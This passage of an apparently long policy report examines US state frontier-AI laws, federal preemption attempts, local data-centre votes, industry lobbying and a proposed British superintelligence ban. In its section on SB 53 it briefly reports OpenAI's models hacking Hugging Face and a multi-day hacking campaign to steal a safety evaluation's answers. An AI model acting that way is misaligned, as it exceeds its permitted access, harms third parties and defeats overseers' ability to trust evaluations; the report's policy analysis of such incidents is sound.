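| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit is the newest idea. The developer hires and pays an auditor with expertise in frontier safety, but neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer can require this to happen on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

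*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) notes that state policymakers often have limited technical expertise, and finds that the 18 state AI committees that had published reports stressed benefits over risks. The audit partly makes up for the state's lack of specialists. But it covers compliance with the law, so an auditor could approve a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework. There may also be too few auditors who know enough about frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them.

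The penalties are small for companies of this size. $3 million would cover about 40 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that California's limit applies to each violation, so the total could be higher. Even so, developers probably have more to fear from the publicity than from the fines.

### What the state laws have changed

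The most visible result of SB 53 so far is documentation. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law, but said much of it grew out of practices it had followed for years. The company expects the law to stop developers from quietly abandoning such commitments as competition intensifies. That would be real influence, but only when a company wanted to weaken its safeguards and decided not to.

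An early dispute showed that the commitments may be hard to enforce. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to word those commitments loosely.

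The law then did not cover the summer's most serious incident, the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category seems closer to the hack because it covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Illinois uses much the same definition, so its law might well not have covered the hack either.

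State attorneys general turned to older laws instead. A letter of 4 August from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials in other states described a several-day hacking campaign to steal the answers to a safety evaluation. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. These laws don't depend on how much computing power a model used or how many people it hurt.

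OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Safety laws are meant to produce this kind of change, but OpenAI acted because of its own accident, and SB 53 didn't require the change.

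In September California passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By early December, none of these measures had visibly changed an AI model.

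California's SB 53 has had its clearest effect on other legislatures. New York and Illinois largely adopted its definitions and thresholds, so a developer can use one compliance programme for all three states. The strictest deadline will tend to become the norm. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, hopes that the reports developers file will also give federal lawmakers evidence they now lack.

### Federal attempts to override the states

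Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A president can't do so alone, but can sue states or withhold some federal money.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan tells agencies to limit AI funding to states whose rules might make it less effective | State legislatures kept passing AI laws |
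| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | SB 53 took effect three weeks later |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |

The June draft would have imposed new federal rules on AI developers as well as preempting state laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois does. Its sponsors were a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, but a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

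The threat to funding also has limits. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) tells agencies to act only as far as existing law allows, and says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each federal attempt since December 2025, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

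The states are therefore winning so far, though mainly because Congress can't agree on a law to replace theirs. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms but thinks the new Democratic Congress could produce a national standard. Illinois has prepared for one by letting developers comply with its law if they follow federal rules that the state considers equivalent. It has also reserved AI regulation for the state government, which restricts its towns much as Washington wants to restrict the states.

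### Data centres on the ballot

Local voters can sometimes decide where a company builds its data centres, though they have no power over how it trains its models. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities, reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

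These votes can stop a particular project, as its neighbours wanted, but they may not reduce the total amount of computing power. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so a developer that loses one vote has many other places to try. And if chips are the main constraint on building, as CNAS argues, those meant for a rejected site will mostly go elsewhere.

However, a developer that has already arranged the large electricity supply a good site needs may lose years by starting again elsewhere. Voters could reduce building if they rejected many such sites at once, or if companies stopped proposing them for fear of rejection.

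Even then, the effect on frontier AI would be modest. If local votes permanently removed 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and nobody replaced it, the world would reach any given level of capacity about 16 days later, at the current rate of growth. Removing 20% would delay this by about ten weeks. A particular developer could suffer much more if the lost site was meant for its next model.

If the companies whose projects were rejected obtain permits for similar capacity elsewhere within a year or two, the votes will only have moved construction. One month after the election, it is too early to tell. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which could make data centres harder to finance everywhere if it lasts. But investors were probably reacting more to the new Congress than to 41 local votes.

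### What companies got for their lobbying

Companies understand the technology better than most legislators do and have the resources to explain their view of it at length. Their best-documented success is in California, where the second attempt at a frontier AI law was more favorable to them than the first.

California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of some AI models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it, as did eight of California's members of Congress, which was unusual for a state bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, requires developers to publish their safety practices but not to pass a test.

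Lobbyists then helped to narrow the second bill too. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that it lost safety and liability provisions after industry pressure. A later article by Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), finds that late amendments also reduced the number of employees protected when they report dangers. In Illinois, protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem in another team's work may not be protected.

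It is harder to say what Newsom would have done without the lobbying. His stated reason for the veto was that SB 1047 set strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). But the companies wanted a weaker law and got one, and Newsom's order of September 2026 revived part of what he had vetoed. The industry's opposition probably helped delay a kill-switch requirement by at least two years.

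Companies don't always get the policies they want. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws, and Newsom signed both. He also signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, which the state's chamber of commerce had opposed, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In Washington, the executives who objected to Trump's June order delayed it by 12 days but seem to have changed little in it.

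The industry is also divided. OpenAI supported the auditing laws, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. A year earlier it had lobbied against the law, warning that small companies couldn't afford to comply with rules meant for large ones. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules could create a "moat" around established developers, though he also thinks they may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time for a difficult amendment.

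Election spending is much harder to connect to a result. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who prefer a light national standard to separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

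Congress had refused to override the states before either group began spending, so its continued refusal is not evidence that Anthropic's money worked. The midterms are also weak evidence of the money's effect because, as Smith notes, AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Better evidence would be a legislator who changed position on a bill after one of these groups spent money in their district, or threatened to.

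### A campaign to ban superintelligence in Britain

ControlAI, which helped to design the proposed middle-power agreement, has also drafted a bill for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, defined as one that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

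Nobody has a reliable test for such a system, so the bill relies heavily on three kinds of warning sign. The first is computing power, whose suppliers would have to record who uses it and report suspicious customers. The second is an AI system's ability to do certain things without meaningful human direction, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The third is the automation of AI research, which the bill would ban.

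A person who set out to make an AI system materially better at one of these skills could go to prison for life, because the bill treats that as helping to develop superintelligence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The ban also applies to the government.

This would be a far stronger rule than anything in California or the EU. Leading developers already automate part of their research and have released models that can break into well-defended networks, so London-based Google DeepMind would probably have to stop some of its current work or move it abroad. The bill is meant to prevent development within Britain but can't do much about laboratories in San Francisco. ControlAI evidently knows this, because the bill also commits Britain to seeking an international ban.

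The main achievement of ControlAI's campaign so far is a list of supporters. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined the campaign's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. This is impressive for a small organisation with no official power. But a law much milder than a ban or life sentences would satisfy that call, so the list doesn't show how many of them would vote for either. Signing was also a small commitment, since it didn't require them to defy their party or vote for anything.

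The prime minister's call in November for humans to keep control of AI overlaps with ControlAI's message, and members of Parliament who had heard from the group may have made him more receptive to it. But he had other reasons to worry, including the warning from AISI's directors. The campaign's influence would be clearer if a government bill adopted one of ControlAI's less obvious proposals, such as requiring suppliers of computing power to report suspicious customers. No developer is known to have changed a model because of the campaign.
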